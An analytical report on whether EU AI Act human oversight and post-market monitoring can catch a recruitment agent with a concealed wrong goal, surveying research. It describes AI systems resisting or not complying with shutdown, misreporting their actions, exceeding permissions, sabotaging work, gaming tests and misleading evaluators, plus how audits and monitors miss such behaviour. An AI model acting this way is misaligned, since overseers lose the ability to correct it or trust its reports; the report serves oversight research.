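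### Training that rewards looking right

How often a reviewer catches errors also depends on how the developer trained the system. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict people's ratings, and the developer trains the system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. This can reward the system for seeming right even when it is wrong, much as training on thumbs-up ratings contributed to GPT-4o's flattery.

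In the best-known test of this, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024) gave people three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long text, which they could consult. On questions the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, these evaluators approved 41.0% of its answers before and 65.1% after. With a different reward model, approval rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. The model's accuracy hardly improved.

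These figures are now in doubt. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a re-examination on the blog of ICLR, a machine-learning conference, found that the training code cut the texts so short that 86 to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model was not given the text at all, so it could reward answers only for being plausible, not for being true. When the re-examiners supplied the full texts and switched to a newer model, the same kind of training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They repaired only one of the three set-ups and did not rerun the study with people, so nobody knows how evaluators would have judged the repaired model. They accept that the underlying risk is plausible.

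The original result was probably too large, but the correction also shows when to expect the problem. Training for approval produced convincing wrong answers when the source of approval could not check them. Recruiters who give approval without ever opening the applicants' files would create this condition.

### Innocuous text that carries a trait

Text can also contain a trace of its author's goal that no reader would notice. Alex Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 and called the effect subliminal learning. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes how they instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They then trained a "student", a copy of the same underlying model, on those numbers. The student chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. A broadly misaligned teacher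 also passed on its misalignment through numbers, even after the researchers removed numbers with negative associations.

Gisler and colleagues repeated the experiment with ordinary prose. Their teacher model paraphrased 1,000 sentences that had nothing to do with animals, and a second model discarded any paraphrase that changed the original meaning. A teacher that preferred dolphins still raised its student's preference for dolphins by 19.1 points, and one that preferred eagles raised its student's preference for eagles by 11.1 points. For wolves, elephants and owls, the effect was small or not statistically significant. When the sentences insulted dolphins and the teacher faithfully paraphrased the insults, the student's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points.

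Researchers dispute how often this happens outside the laboratory. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) attribute it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common, low-compute training method that leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small add-on. The effect disappeared when they trained the whole model. It also depended heavily on context: one student model mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers when given the opening instructions used in training, but in only 13.0% when given none.

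*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) rejects the conclusion that LoRA is the cause. When students were trained on the same 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, one with all its weights trained named cats 3% of the time, and one with the smallest LoRA add-on did so 87% of the time. But other standard ways of restraining how far training changes a model also strengthened the effect, as did more data. Full training could also pass on the preference, though it needed far more examples. The effect is therefore not confined to one method, but a provider can't yet predict with confidence when it will occur.

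These experiments show that a reader can rightly approve every item in a collection and still learn nothing about the disposition of the model that wrote it. Checking a recruitment agent's summaries is therefore not enough if the provider trains the agent's next version on them. The effect is strongest when teacher and student share an underlying model, as successive versions of a product often do. Gisler and colleagues suggest recording where training data came from and testing the model that produced it. The experiments do not show that harmful content can get past a careful reader, because reading a faithful paraphrase harms nobody.

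Some influence of this kind can be detected in the data. Feng and colleagues report that people and other models can often identify a teacher model's hidden preference by reading its data, even after filtering, when the teacher answers ordinary instructions instead of continuing number sequences.

### Counting across many rankings

An employer can detect a tilt without finding a single tilted output. Suppose it collects 1,000 pairs of applicants who are so close in suitability that a sensible recruiter could put either first. In each pair, one person has had a career break and the other hasn't. The agent puts the person without a break first in 580 pairs, or 58%. If breaks made no difference, the expected number would be 500, with a standard error of √(1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 15.8. The result therefore lies

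(580 − 500) / 15.8 ≈ 5.1

standard errors from chance. Luck alone would produce so large a gap, in either direction, about once in two million attempts.

The recruiter could read all 1,000 rankings and object to none of them. A preference against career breaks needs to decide only 160 of the pairs to produce this total, if the other 840 split evenly. Half of those 160 would have gone the same way without the preference, which leaves about 80 applicants whom the agent placed second because of their break. The power to override an output is of little use because nobody can tell which 80 applicants these are, so the provider has to change the agent.

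The count depends on a judgment that the pairs are equal. If applicants with a break are slightly weaker on average, an agent with the right goal might also produce 580. The employer can remove this doubt by writing the applications itself and submitting the same CV twice, with and without the break. But an agent with a concealed wrong goal might recognise the invented applications as a test.

Detecting a tilt also takes many pairs. The same 58% in 100 pairs is only 1.6 standard errors from chance, a gap that arises fairly often by luck. An employer needs roughly 300 pairs for a good chance of detecting a tilt of this size at the usual 5% significance level, and many thousands to detect a rate of 52%.

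Above all, the employer has to know which attribute to check. If it had sorted the same pairs by which applicant spoke better French, it might have found an even split and concluded that the agent was fair. It could test every attribute it has on record, but if 100 of them are irrelevant, about five will appear significant at the 5% level by luck. Requiring stronger evidence solves that problem, and a result of 5.1 standard errors would still easily pass, but smaller biases would not. The employer also can't test attributes it has no record of, and few employers know, for example, which applicants are looking after a sick parent.

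Finding a bias also does not necessarily reveal the goal behind it, which here is still length of stay. If the provider only removes career breaks from the agent's input, the agent can still favour applicants who are likely to stay by using other details, such as distance from the workplace. To identify the goal, the employer would have to notice several biases and work out what they have in common.

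### Post-market monitoring under Article 72

The AI Act assigns aggregate review mainly to the provider. Article 72 requires the provider of a high-risk system to monitor it after sale by actively and systematically collecting, documenting and analysing data on its performance throughout its lifetime. The provider uses this data to evaluate whether the system still meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The data may come from deployers or other sources. The provider must base the monitoring on a written plan that forms part of the technical documentation.

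A provider can see patterns that no single customer can. If the agent prefers applicants without a career break in only 52% of pairs, an employer with 1,000 pairs will find a gap of 1.3 standard errors from an even split and rightly conclude that it could be chance. A provider that pools 50,000 pairs from fifty such employers will find a gap of about 9 standard errors.

But Article 72 does not tell the provider which attributes to examine. The provider will naturally plan its monitoring around the risks it has already identified, as it does when it writes the deployer's instructions. If it measures performance by how accurately the agent predicts who will stay, years of monitoring will confirm that the agent performs well. Much of the information that could correct this conclusion, such as how well the appointed people did their jobs, is in the employers' files. Article 26 requires deployers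 to pass on information from their own monitoring where relevant, but an employer that sees nothing wrong with any ranking may think it has nothing relevant to report.

Article 72 therefore provides the volume of outputs that the recruiter lacks under Article 14, but not a hypothesis about what to look for in them. This monitoring could reveal more if providers and their customers agreed on an outside measure of success, and if the plan listed attributes that nobody yet had a reason to suspect.

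### When averages miss what single cases reveal

Aggregate scores are good for detecting a slight bias across many outputs but poor for detecting a few very bad ones. If 20 transcripts out of 2,000 score 9 for suspicious behaviour and the rest score 2, the average is 2.07, and an analyst comparing averages will probably miss the 20.

Anthropic encountered this problem when it tested its own checks. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage work at the company, but not to hide the sabotage, and mixed them with two harmless versions. An automated agent ran the usual pre-release tests and scored the roughly 2,100 transcripts they produced. A human auditor who did not know which versions were which then had two hours to identify them.

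The auditor identified all five correctly. On their own, the automated summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The averages for the other two were no worse than those of the harmless versions. The agent had nearly always scored the incriminating transcripts correctly, but it lost this evidence when it combined thousands of results. The auditor recovered the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts.

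The test was unusually noisy because even the harmless versions behaved more erratically than the models Anthropic releases. Treutlein and colleagues say that comparing the saboteurs' averages with the released model's would have exposed all three. Actions such as deleting data also revealed the saboteurs, and some wrote openly about their aim. An auditor would find less in the worst transcripts of a model that only slanted its presentation of information and left things out.

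Still, the result gives some support to human review of outputs, if someone first selects which outputs to read. For the recruitment agent, the employer could use software to find the rankings that differ most from an independent estimate of suitability, and give the recruiter those instead of a random sample. The employer would also need the totals, because it can't know in advance whether a wrong goal will skew all the rankings slightly or distort a few of them badly.

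### Searching for a hidden objective

When nobody knows what to count, someone has to investigate the system and form a hypothesis. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether people could do this. They trained a language model with a concealed objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta et al., 2025) reports that the model exploited systematic biases in reward models. For example, reward models gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate, so the model added chocolate where it didn't belong. A reviewer who saw one such recipe would see only a poor suggestion, and would have to connect it with many other oddities to recognize the objective.

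Of the four teams, the three with access to the model's internal workings and training data identified the objective. The fourth could only converse with the model, and it failed. Four teams are too few for firm conclusions about the effect of access, and the teams may have differed in skill, but the fourth team's access was closest to that of a deployer's overseer.

Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic therefore used AI agents as investigators. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that one agent, which holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel, uncovered 7 of 10 behaviours planted in test models.

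Sheshadri and colleagues ran a larger trial on the 56 models in AuditBench. An investigating agent examined each model 16 times with each set of tools, and a run counted as successful if any of the agent's ten final guesses described the planted behaviour. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation alone and in 58.0% with the best tool, which has another model write many varied openings for the examined model to continue. Success also depended on how the researchers had trained the examined model. The average success rate across all tools was 51.3% for the easiest group and 22.2% for the hardest, where no tool improved on ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points.

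These results complicate the lesson about access, because tools that inspect a model's internal workings helped with some models but did worse overall than the best tools that use only its text. However, the best text-only tools make the model continue raw text outside the normal chat format, which an ordinary business customer often can't do. In AuditBench, too, the kind of access closest to the recruiter's was far from the most successful.

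Some behaviours were easy to find in conversation. The agent discovered that a model was withholding information to protect animals in 60 of 64 runs. It rarely discovered the favourable treatment of Anthropic's researchers, because that behaviour is noticeable only when one compares replies to different users. One tool had the model write the user's side of the conversation, and the invented users often claimed to work at Anthropic. This clue effectively showed the agent which attribute to test. It then compared how the model treated users from different companies, and found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

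Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that checking a hypothesis is easy but generating the right one is hard. In one case, the agent had summaries that plainly described a model growing more enthusiastic as conversations went on, but it mistook this for flattery. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested models that secretly favoured one politician. A fixed set of text-based checks exposed nothing until the auditors knew which politician, and even then no check succeeded more than 17% of the time.

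Researchers planted the faults in all these models. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted faults may be easier to find than ones that arise diffusely in ordinary training. Wen and colleagues provide a little evidence for this. A detection method that had been almost perfect on a model with planted faults did no better than chance on their own model, whose misleading answers nobody had planned. The doubts about their training set-up also apply to this finding.

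The recruiter is unlikely to find the agent's goal by reading its summaries, but she may be the person best able to suggest where to look. She knows the applicants, hears from managers about the people they appointed, and may notice that strong candidates with other offers keep ending up in the middle of the list. That observation is too vague to justify overriding any one ranking, but it gives a provider that has 50,000 pairs and doesn't know what to count a hypothesis it can test in an afternoon. Article 14 requires the provider to let her disregard an output, but neither Article 14 nor Article 72 expressly gives her a way to report a suspicion about the outputs as a whole.

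## Override and the stop button: what interruption assumes

A recruiter who distrusts the agent can intervene without first working out its goal. Article 14(4)(d) lets her disregard or reverse its output, and Article 14(4)(e) lets her halt the agent. But she can reverse an action only if its effects can still be undone, and halting the agent helps only if it does stop and stopping causes no harm.

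### Actions that nobody can take back

The recruiter can disregard a ranking if she reviews it before anyone acts on it. Reversing an output is harder. She can write to a rejected applicant and reopen the application, but the employer will have lost him if he has already signed a contract elsewhere.

Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that Article 14(4) presupposes control that is difficult to establish over agents, because it assumes that people can follow an agent's behaviour as it happens and that halting or reversing its actions is technically feasible. They describe a trial in which Anthropic's Claude ran a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Switching the agent off a minute after it ordered the fish would not have cancelled the order. A person, or the agent once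 restarted, would still have had to do that.

An employer can make some actions reversible by delaying them. If the system holds every rejection for 24 hours, the recruiter has a day to override it. But the delay makes the agent slower, and speed is much of the reason for buying one.

### What counts as a safe state

Article 14 requires a procedure that lets the system halt "in a safe state" but does not define the term, which leaves the provider to decide what it means for each product. A simple machine such as a circular saw is safe once its blade stops, but an aircraft in flight has to land before it can stop safely.

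*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) shows how quickly stopping a system becomes difficult. A program on a single computer can save its state to disk and turn off the power. But an AI system that is putting up a building may endanger people nearby if it drops control of its heavy machinery the moment the stop signal arrives. If it has to dismantle what it has started, parts of it must stay active for hours or days, so the "stopped" system is still acting.

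The recruitment agent has a milder version of the problem. If it is moving 300 applications between databases and deleting each original, an abrupt halt could leave a file in neither place. The provider foresaw this task, so it can have the agent finish the current file before stopping. But Gardhouse and colleagues point out that agents often work in situations nobody foresaw. An automatic kill switch needs a list of triggering events, and a rollback needs a defined safe state to return to. A person with a stop button doesn't need the list, but she has to recognise for herself when to press it.

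Running many agents in parallel leaves the person overseeing them less time to intervene. Suppose an employer runs 30 copies of a recruiting agent, each sending a message every ten seconds. If the recruiter overseeing them needs five minutes to notice a problem and press the stop button, 900 messages will have gone out. Some copies may also have passed work to other software, such as another company's scheduling agent, which never receives the stop command.

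*Human Control* (2023) presents a formal model of shutdown that separates whether the agent decides to obey from whether it and all its subagents have actually shut down. An inspector who checks only whether the main agent obeyed could pass a product whose subagents are still running. Article 14(4)(e) refers to interrupting "the system", and regulators will have to decide whether that includes subagents.

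### Why a goal can favour staying on

All these difficulties arise even with a fully cooperative agent. Another set of difficulties comes from the agent's goal. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, contrasts two kinds of system. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, has no information about its off switch and no means of affecting it, so it shuts down whenever people want it to. A more capable agent might have both, and then three premises lead to trouble:

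- the agent chooses actions according to how far it expects them to advance its goal;
- it can usually advance that goal further while it is running;
- some of its available actions make it less likely that people will stop it.

Such an agent will favour those actions unless their drawbacks outweigh their benefits. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead", so the agent doesn't need a fear of death or a special goal of survival to act this way.

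Soares and colleagues used "corrigible" for a system free of this tendency, and set four conditions:

- It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
- It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures such as a shutdown button, or at least reports that they have broken.
- It preserves people's ability to correct it, including when it modifies itself or creates other systems.

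The stop button in Article 14(4)(e) corresponds to part of the first condition. Nothing in the article corresponds to the third or fourth, although recital 73 comes closer when it refers to a system "responsive to the human operator".

Soares and colleagues then tried to write a goal that would make an agent neutral about whether its button is pressed. The goal used one score, U_N, for normal work and another, U_S, for shutting down after a press. The agent gains by preventing the press if shutdown scores too low, and by provoking it, perhaps by doing something harmful, if shutdown scores too high. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes an extreme case, in which an agent's rewards are negative everywhere except in the off state. That agent shuts down as soon as it can, which makes it fairly safe but not very useful.

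The obvious remedy is to balance the two. For each action *a*, the designer adds to the shutdown score the correction

f(a) = E[U_N | not pressed, a] − E[U_S | pressed, a]

so that the agent expects the same total whether or not anyone presses the button. This technique, *utility indifference*, removes the incentive to pay for a change in the odds of a press. But it has two faults.

The agent may press the button itself after bad luck. Suppose it scores 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so its expected score is 5 if it only watches the toss. If it instead builds an arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, when the agent scores 10. The correction credits the pressed case with whatever the agent expects in the unpressed case, so this plan scores 10 however the coin lands.

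Under utility indifference, the agent also has no reason to give up even a little utility to make the systems it creates obey a stop command. It could accept its own shutdown and still leave its subagents running.

Soares and colleagues also reject the idea of simply penalising an agent for manipulation. The agent would still have a motive to manipulate, so it would have reason to look for methods that the penalty's definition did not cover. They compare adding such a penalty to fitting a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread.

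### Learning from interruptions

A system that learns by trial and error might learn to avoid interruption without any planning. Suppose the recruiter often stops the agent when it works on senior posts. The agent gets less reward from those posts, so it may learn to favour junior posts or avoid the recruiter.

In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong showed that whether an agent learns to avoid interruption depends on its learning rule. Q-learning values an action by the best that could follow it, so a later interruption does not count against the action. Sarsa needs to be modified because it values an action by what the agent actually did next, including what it did under interruption. With a suitable rule, the agent eventually learns to behave as if it will never be interrupted.

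This guarantee covers only particular learning rules under stated conditions. A provider that builds its agent on a language model trained in other ways needs a separate proof to claim it.

### Thornley's three theorems

Thornley defines the shutdown problem as designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses the stop button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He uses "prefers" to describe how an agent reliably chooses, not what it feels.

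His first theorem links preferences to behaviour. An agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent the press, and one that prefers a press will try to cause it. The theorem assumes that the agent

- ranks two options the same way whatever else is available;
- has transitive preferences, so that if it ranks A above B and B above C, it ranks A above C;
- plans at least one step ahead;
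- prefers a higher chance of the outcome it prefers;
- does not care how probability is divided between outcomes it ranks equally;
- does not care, in itself, whether it has tampered with the button.

The next theorem suggests that useful agents will often have such a preference. It adds the assumption of *completeness*, which means that for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Suppose an agent can discover zero to five facts in either a short run or a long one. To be useful, it must prefer more facts to fewer in runs of equal length. If it is indifferent between three facts in a short run and three in a long run, it must prefer four in the long run to three in the short. Of the 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one, it can be indifferent in at most six, so in at least 30 it prefers either the short run or the long one.

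The last theorem is about what the agent will sacrifice to prevent a shutdown. If it is patient enough to prefer finding 101 facts in the next period to 50 in this one, it will also give up 50 facts now to prevent a shutdown and find 101 later. More patient agents will give up more. Since patience and fine discrimination are part of what makes an agent useful, Thornley concludes that there is a trade-off between an agent's usefulness and its willingness to shut down.

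A developer could try to make the last premise of the first theorem false by training the agent to avoid tampering. Thornley doubts that this is enough, because there are many ways to keep people from pressing a button. Nobody can yet confirm that an agent has learned a general aversion to tampering instead of a list of forbidden methods, or that the aversion is strong enough to outweigh a large gain.

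Thornley's own proposal, in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), gives up completeness. It would train agents to have preferences only between courses of events of the same length (POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories"). The fact-finding agent would still prefer four facts to three in runs of the same length. But it would have no preference between a short run and a long one, even if the long one yielded more facts, so it would have no reason to spend resources on changing how long it runs.

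Critics of this proposal include John Wentworth and David Lorell, who have argued that agents with such gaps in their preferences end up choosing strategies that are worse whatever happens. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* disputes this claim. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) criticizes the proposal for reducing performance. Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents on this principle to collect coins in small grid worlds, where pressing a button prolonged the game. The agents collected nearly as many coins as possible for each length of game, but picked the length roughly at random. Such an agent would often choose the short game even if a longer one offered a thousand times as many coins. A provider might accept that in a product whose customers decide how long it runs.

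Thorstad also questions whether the theorems describe the situation that matters. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. Likewise, an agent may prefer to keep running but prefer to stop once someone asks it to. The request also suggests to the agent that carrying on would have bad results. Thorstad is responding to the claim that people could not stop an agent on the verge of an existential catastrophe, when the request would be emphatic and the stakes plain. A recruiter who halts a batch of rejections gives much weaker evidence of bad results, so Thorstad's argument is less reassuring for everyday oversight.

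### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes the idea that a stop request carries information. A robot aims to benefit a human but is uncertain what would benefit her. When considering an action, it can act at once, bypassing her; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait, which leaves her free to switch it off.

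Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the robot waits and she always decides correctly, she allows the good action and blocks the bad one, which is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. If she makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, waiting is worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 20 × e = 8 − 12e

This is more than 4 only if *e* is below one third. Below that threshold, the robot serves its own aim best by leaving the switch alone, because it learns something about the action from her decision. It would learn nothing from a lightning strike that turned it off at random, so it would have no reason to leave itself exposed to one.

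The robot's incentive to defer shrinks as it grows more confident. If it is certain that the action is worth +10, acting is worth 10 and waiting is worth 10 × (1 − e), so it gains nothing by deferring to a perfect human and loses by deferring to a fallible one.

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Error rate below which deferring is better |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 33% |
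| 0.90 | 7 | 18% |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 9.5% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 2% |
| 1 | 10 | Deferring is never better |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept this consequence. They write that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the child a big red off switch.

A single error rate hides a further problem. When the human lets a bad action through, the robot does no worse than if it had acted alone. Deferring costs it something only when she blocks a good action. With a hit rate *h* (the share of bad actions she blocks) and a false-alarm rate *q* (the share of good ones), the gain from deferring at a confidence of 0.95 is

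0.05 × 20 × h − 0.95 × 10 × q = h − 9.5q

The trusting reviewer in the earlier signal-detection example caught 30% of errors and flagged 2.3% of correct entries, for a gain of about 0.08. The suspicious reviewer caught 78% and flagged 23%, for a loss of about 1.4. A confident robot that reasoned this way would defer to the reviewer who rarely objects and bypass the one who catches more errors. At a confidence of 0.8, it would defer to both.

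### Objections to relying on the system's uncertainty

The game assumes that the robot's aim is to benefit the human. An agent that ranks applicants by how long they are likely to stay has a different aim, and the recruiter's veto gives it no information about that, so it gains nothing by deferring to her. The game therefore models a system that is unsure how to achieve the right goal, and leaves out systems with wrong goals that oversight would have to correct.

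Soares and colleagues had already made a similar objection. Suppose programmers tell a system to maximise people's inner satisfaction and leave it uncertain about what satisfies them. The system will study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and still resist when people try to stop it from drugging them. It is uncertain only about the facts, and the mistake is in the rule for turning those facts into a goal.

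Even with a sound rule, the system may stop being uncertain. As the table shows, the more it learns about what people want, the less it gains from asking them. Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference. This would do no harm if the system had learned correctly, but it would have equally little reason to defer if it had become confident of something false.

Other work relaxes the model's assumptions about people. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out what the robot does for arbitrary beliefs and patterns of human error, because the original's distributions are typically unrealistic. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) lets the human and the robot each have information the other lacks. The robot may then avoid shutdown even when the human is perfectly rational, and giving the players more information can make it defer either more or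 less. The recruiter is in a similar position, since the agent has read 400 applications and she may have read ten.

The model is still useful as a design idea, because a system that treats a veto as evidence is easier to correct than one that treats it as an obstacle. But if an overseer's control depends on this, she has it only while the system remains uncertain and rates her judgment highly enough, and she can't see either condition from her screen. Article 14 gives her the power to stop the system whether or not the system would benefit from her advice.

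### Tests of current models

Thorstad recounts tests published in 2025 and 2026 in which some leading models did not comply with shutdown in some settings, but he stresses how limited the evidence is. The most comprehensive study he discusses, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, tested thirteen models on only one kind of task, and no significant harm depended on the outcome. The range of tests is now growing. *ShutdownMod* (2026) presents a method for turning any record of an agent's work into a shutdown test.

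A rival explanation is that the instructions conflicted. The models in Schlatter and colleagues' study were told to complete a task, then learned that a shutdown would interrupt it. A model that kept working may have been following the first instruction rather than protecting itself. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind tested this in July 2025. When they told three leading models exactly how to comply, the non-compliance disappeared. It also disappeared when they explained that a more capable system would replace the model, which should have made the models less compliant if they were protecting themselves.

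Confusion probably explains most of these results, but perhaps not all. One of the thirteen models still failed to comply in 72% of trials after a direct instruction to allow the shutdown. The rate fell to 2% when the instruction said that shutdown took priority over everything else. This suggests that the model gave the task too much weight and the stop request too little, which is a fault in its priorities even if self-preservation played no part.

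The explanation matters to the provider, which can fix an ambiguous instruction in an afternoon but may have to retrain a model with the wrong priorities. It matters less to the recruiter when she presses the button. She needs a stop that works however the model responds, and the provider should build one. Typing "please stop" into the agent's chat window leaves the model to interpret the request. A control that ends the program and cancels its passwords works without that interpretation, provided the agent cannot restore them.

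The provider can test a stop button by pressing it halfway through a real task, while subagents are running and an instruction is unfinished, then counting the messages that still go out.

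## Whether the rules presuppose an honest and compliant system

A stop button that works whatever the agent does is useful only to a recruiter who has a reason to press it, and an agent that conceals a wrong goal may never give her one. This suggests an argument that Article 14 works only for the systems that need it least:

1. Each power in Article 14(4) depends on information or channels that the system supplies or leaves intact.
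2. A system with a concealed wrong goal may corrupt that information or those channels.
3. The AI Act does not require anyone to show that a system leaves them uncorrupted.
4. So the duty of human oversight works only for systems that are already honest and compliant.

Gardhouse and colleagues make a similar objection, that Article 14(4) presupposes too much control over agents, but theirs could apply just as well to an honest agent. The argument above is about agents that people could follow if the information about them were true.

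An honest system, in this sense, is one whose reports and behaviour under review give overseers an accurate picture of what it does the rest of the time. A system can fail this standard without intending to mislead. Gardhouse and colleagues report that when Claude ran a vending machine at Anthropic's office, it proposed to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. The proposal does not suggest a hidden plan, but anyone who relied on it would have expected a delivery that Claude could not make.

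### What each power depends on

The five powers depend on the system to very different degrees.

| Power in Article 14(4) | What the recruiter needs | Where she can get it without trusting the agent |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand and monitor | Knowledge of what the agent can do and has done | Records kept by other software, applicants' files |
| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | Training | Her employer |
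| (c) Interpret the output | Knowledge of what a score represents | A comparison of past scores with later results |
| (d) Disregard, override or reverse | A reason to doubt this output, and software that carries out her decision | Her own ranking, a database the agent can't change |
| (e) Intervene or stop | A reason to stop, and a control that works | Alarms outside the agent, a switch that ends the program |

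Whatever the agent does, the recruiter can be aware of automation bias and can disregard any ranking, even for no reason. But she needs information to choose the right rankings to disregard. The first premise is therefore more plausible as a claim about using these powers well than as a claim about having them.

Even then, the information need not come from the agent. The Act requires that high-risk systems be able to record events automatically, and in May the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC released a draft standard on logging, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), for comment. How far the recruiter can trust a log depends on what writes it. If ordinary software between the agent and the personnel database records every file the agent opens and every message it sends, the agent can't falsify the log unless it has access to it. A log made up of the agent's own summaries is just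 another report by the agent. The independent log is better evidence, but it records actions, not reasons. It can show that the agent opened an applicant's file and ranked her ninth, but not that her predicted length of stay determined the ranking.

Complete records still make concealment difficult, because the log preserves the agent's everyday rankings by length of stay for later review. The agent would have to rank by suitability every day to leave no evidence, and then it would do the employer no harm. But someone has to recognise the evidence, which is hard to do from individual rankings.

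Volkswagen's diesel cars show how outside measurement can expose concealed behaviour. Engineers had programmed the cars to recognise an official emissions test and run their pollution controls fully only then, so the cars passed. In 2014 researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by fitting cars with portable instruments and driving them on ordinary roads. They could do this without knowing about the software because they were measuring the emissions that the rules limited, in normal use. Suitability for a job is harder to measure than exhaust. An employer needs months to learn how well someone works, and never learns how well the people it rejected would have worked.

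Oversight of people does not usually presuppose honesty either. An auditor who doubts a bookkeeper asks the bank for the balance. The economic theory of delegation, which Baum and colleagues draw on in part, assumes that the worker knows more than the employer and may have different interests. It relies on reporting rules and limits on authority that allow the employer to detect deviations.

Article 14 permits such independent checks but does not expressly require them. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act does not clearly oblige deployers to carry out the oversight measures that providers identify for them, because the general duty to follow instructions may not extend to setting up complex mechanisms. If the provider leaves the independent checks to the employer deploying the system, the employer may never carry out the checks described in the manual.

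### Whether real systems mislead their overseers

Many high-risk systems are probably too simple to mislead anyone in this way. A typical credit-scoring model takes a few dozen figures about an applicant and returns a number. It can't misreport what it does, because it doesn't write reports. It also returns the same number for the same figures whether a bank clerk or an auditor enters them, and if the auditor uses realistic figures, nothing in the input distinguishes an audit from ordinary use. The presupposition argument therefore has little force for such a model, even if its goal is bad.

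It is hard to say how many high-risk systems are like this. Gardhouse and colleagues cite a study of 106 uses of AI in which experts could not conclusively assign nearly 40% to one of the Act's risk categories, so even the total number of high-risk systems is uncertain.

Even a simple system can behave differently when it is tested. Charles Ofria, a computer scientist who studies evolution in populations of small self-copying programs, once tried to stop his programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. He tested each mutant alone in a separate environment and removed those that copied faster than their ancestors. The programs evolved to recognise the test environment by its inputs and copy slowly there, while still copying quickly in the main population. This required no planning, because the test removed the programs that copied quickly in it and left the others. A provider that repeatedly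 retrains an agent until it passes the same audit risks creating similar conditions.

Evidence about language models needs more careful interpretation. In many published experiments, researchers gave a model a forceful goal, planted a message saying that its developers were about to replace it, and watched whether it lied. These experiments can show that a model is able to mislead people. But a model trained on a lot of fiction may just be continuing the story, and how often it lies in a staged scenario is a poor guide to how often it would lie when used in a personnel department.

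The artificiality of these tests also makes good results weaker evidence. In 2025 developers and outside testers reported that leading models sometimes remarked in their written reasoning that they seemed to be in a test, and that they tended to behave better when they did. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*. It means that a good score partly reflects how the model behaves in tests, though it doesn't establish that the model has a hidden goal, since the model may only have learned that tests reward caution. A critic who dismisses bad behaviour because a test is contrived has the same reason to doubt that good behaviour in it proves honesty.

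In September 2026, OpenAI dropped the planned October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was due to appear in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, explained the decision in an interview that appears in Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. She said the model was better than earlier ones at completing difficult tasks without help, but worse in two ways. It wasn't always honest with users about which actions it had taken, and it went ahead without asking permission, at times using outside tools even when that might be unsafe.

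These false reports are harder to dismiss than lies in a staged scene, because they were part of the reason a company gave up a planned product. But they are not evidence of a concealed goal. A model that earned high ratings in training for finished work might tell everyone it had finished, whether or not it had. The cause makes little difference to the recruiter at first, because a false account of what the agent did spoils her information either way. The second premise therefore doesn't need to assume a hidden goal, since an agent without one can also corrupt the information its overseer relies on.

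Jain also described a trade-off between keeping a model within its permissions and making it persist when it meets an obstacle. Customers buy agents largely for their persistence, so providers have a commercial reason to accept some risk that a model will exceed its permissions.

OpenAI plans to keep the same base model and train it further with rewards for correct behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. Like training on human approval, this could reward convincing reports over true ones unless OpenAI checks the model's reports against an independent record of its actions.

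### From presupposition to requirement

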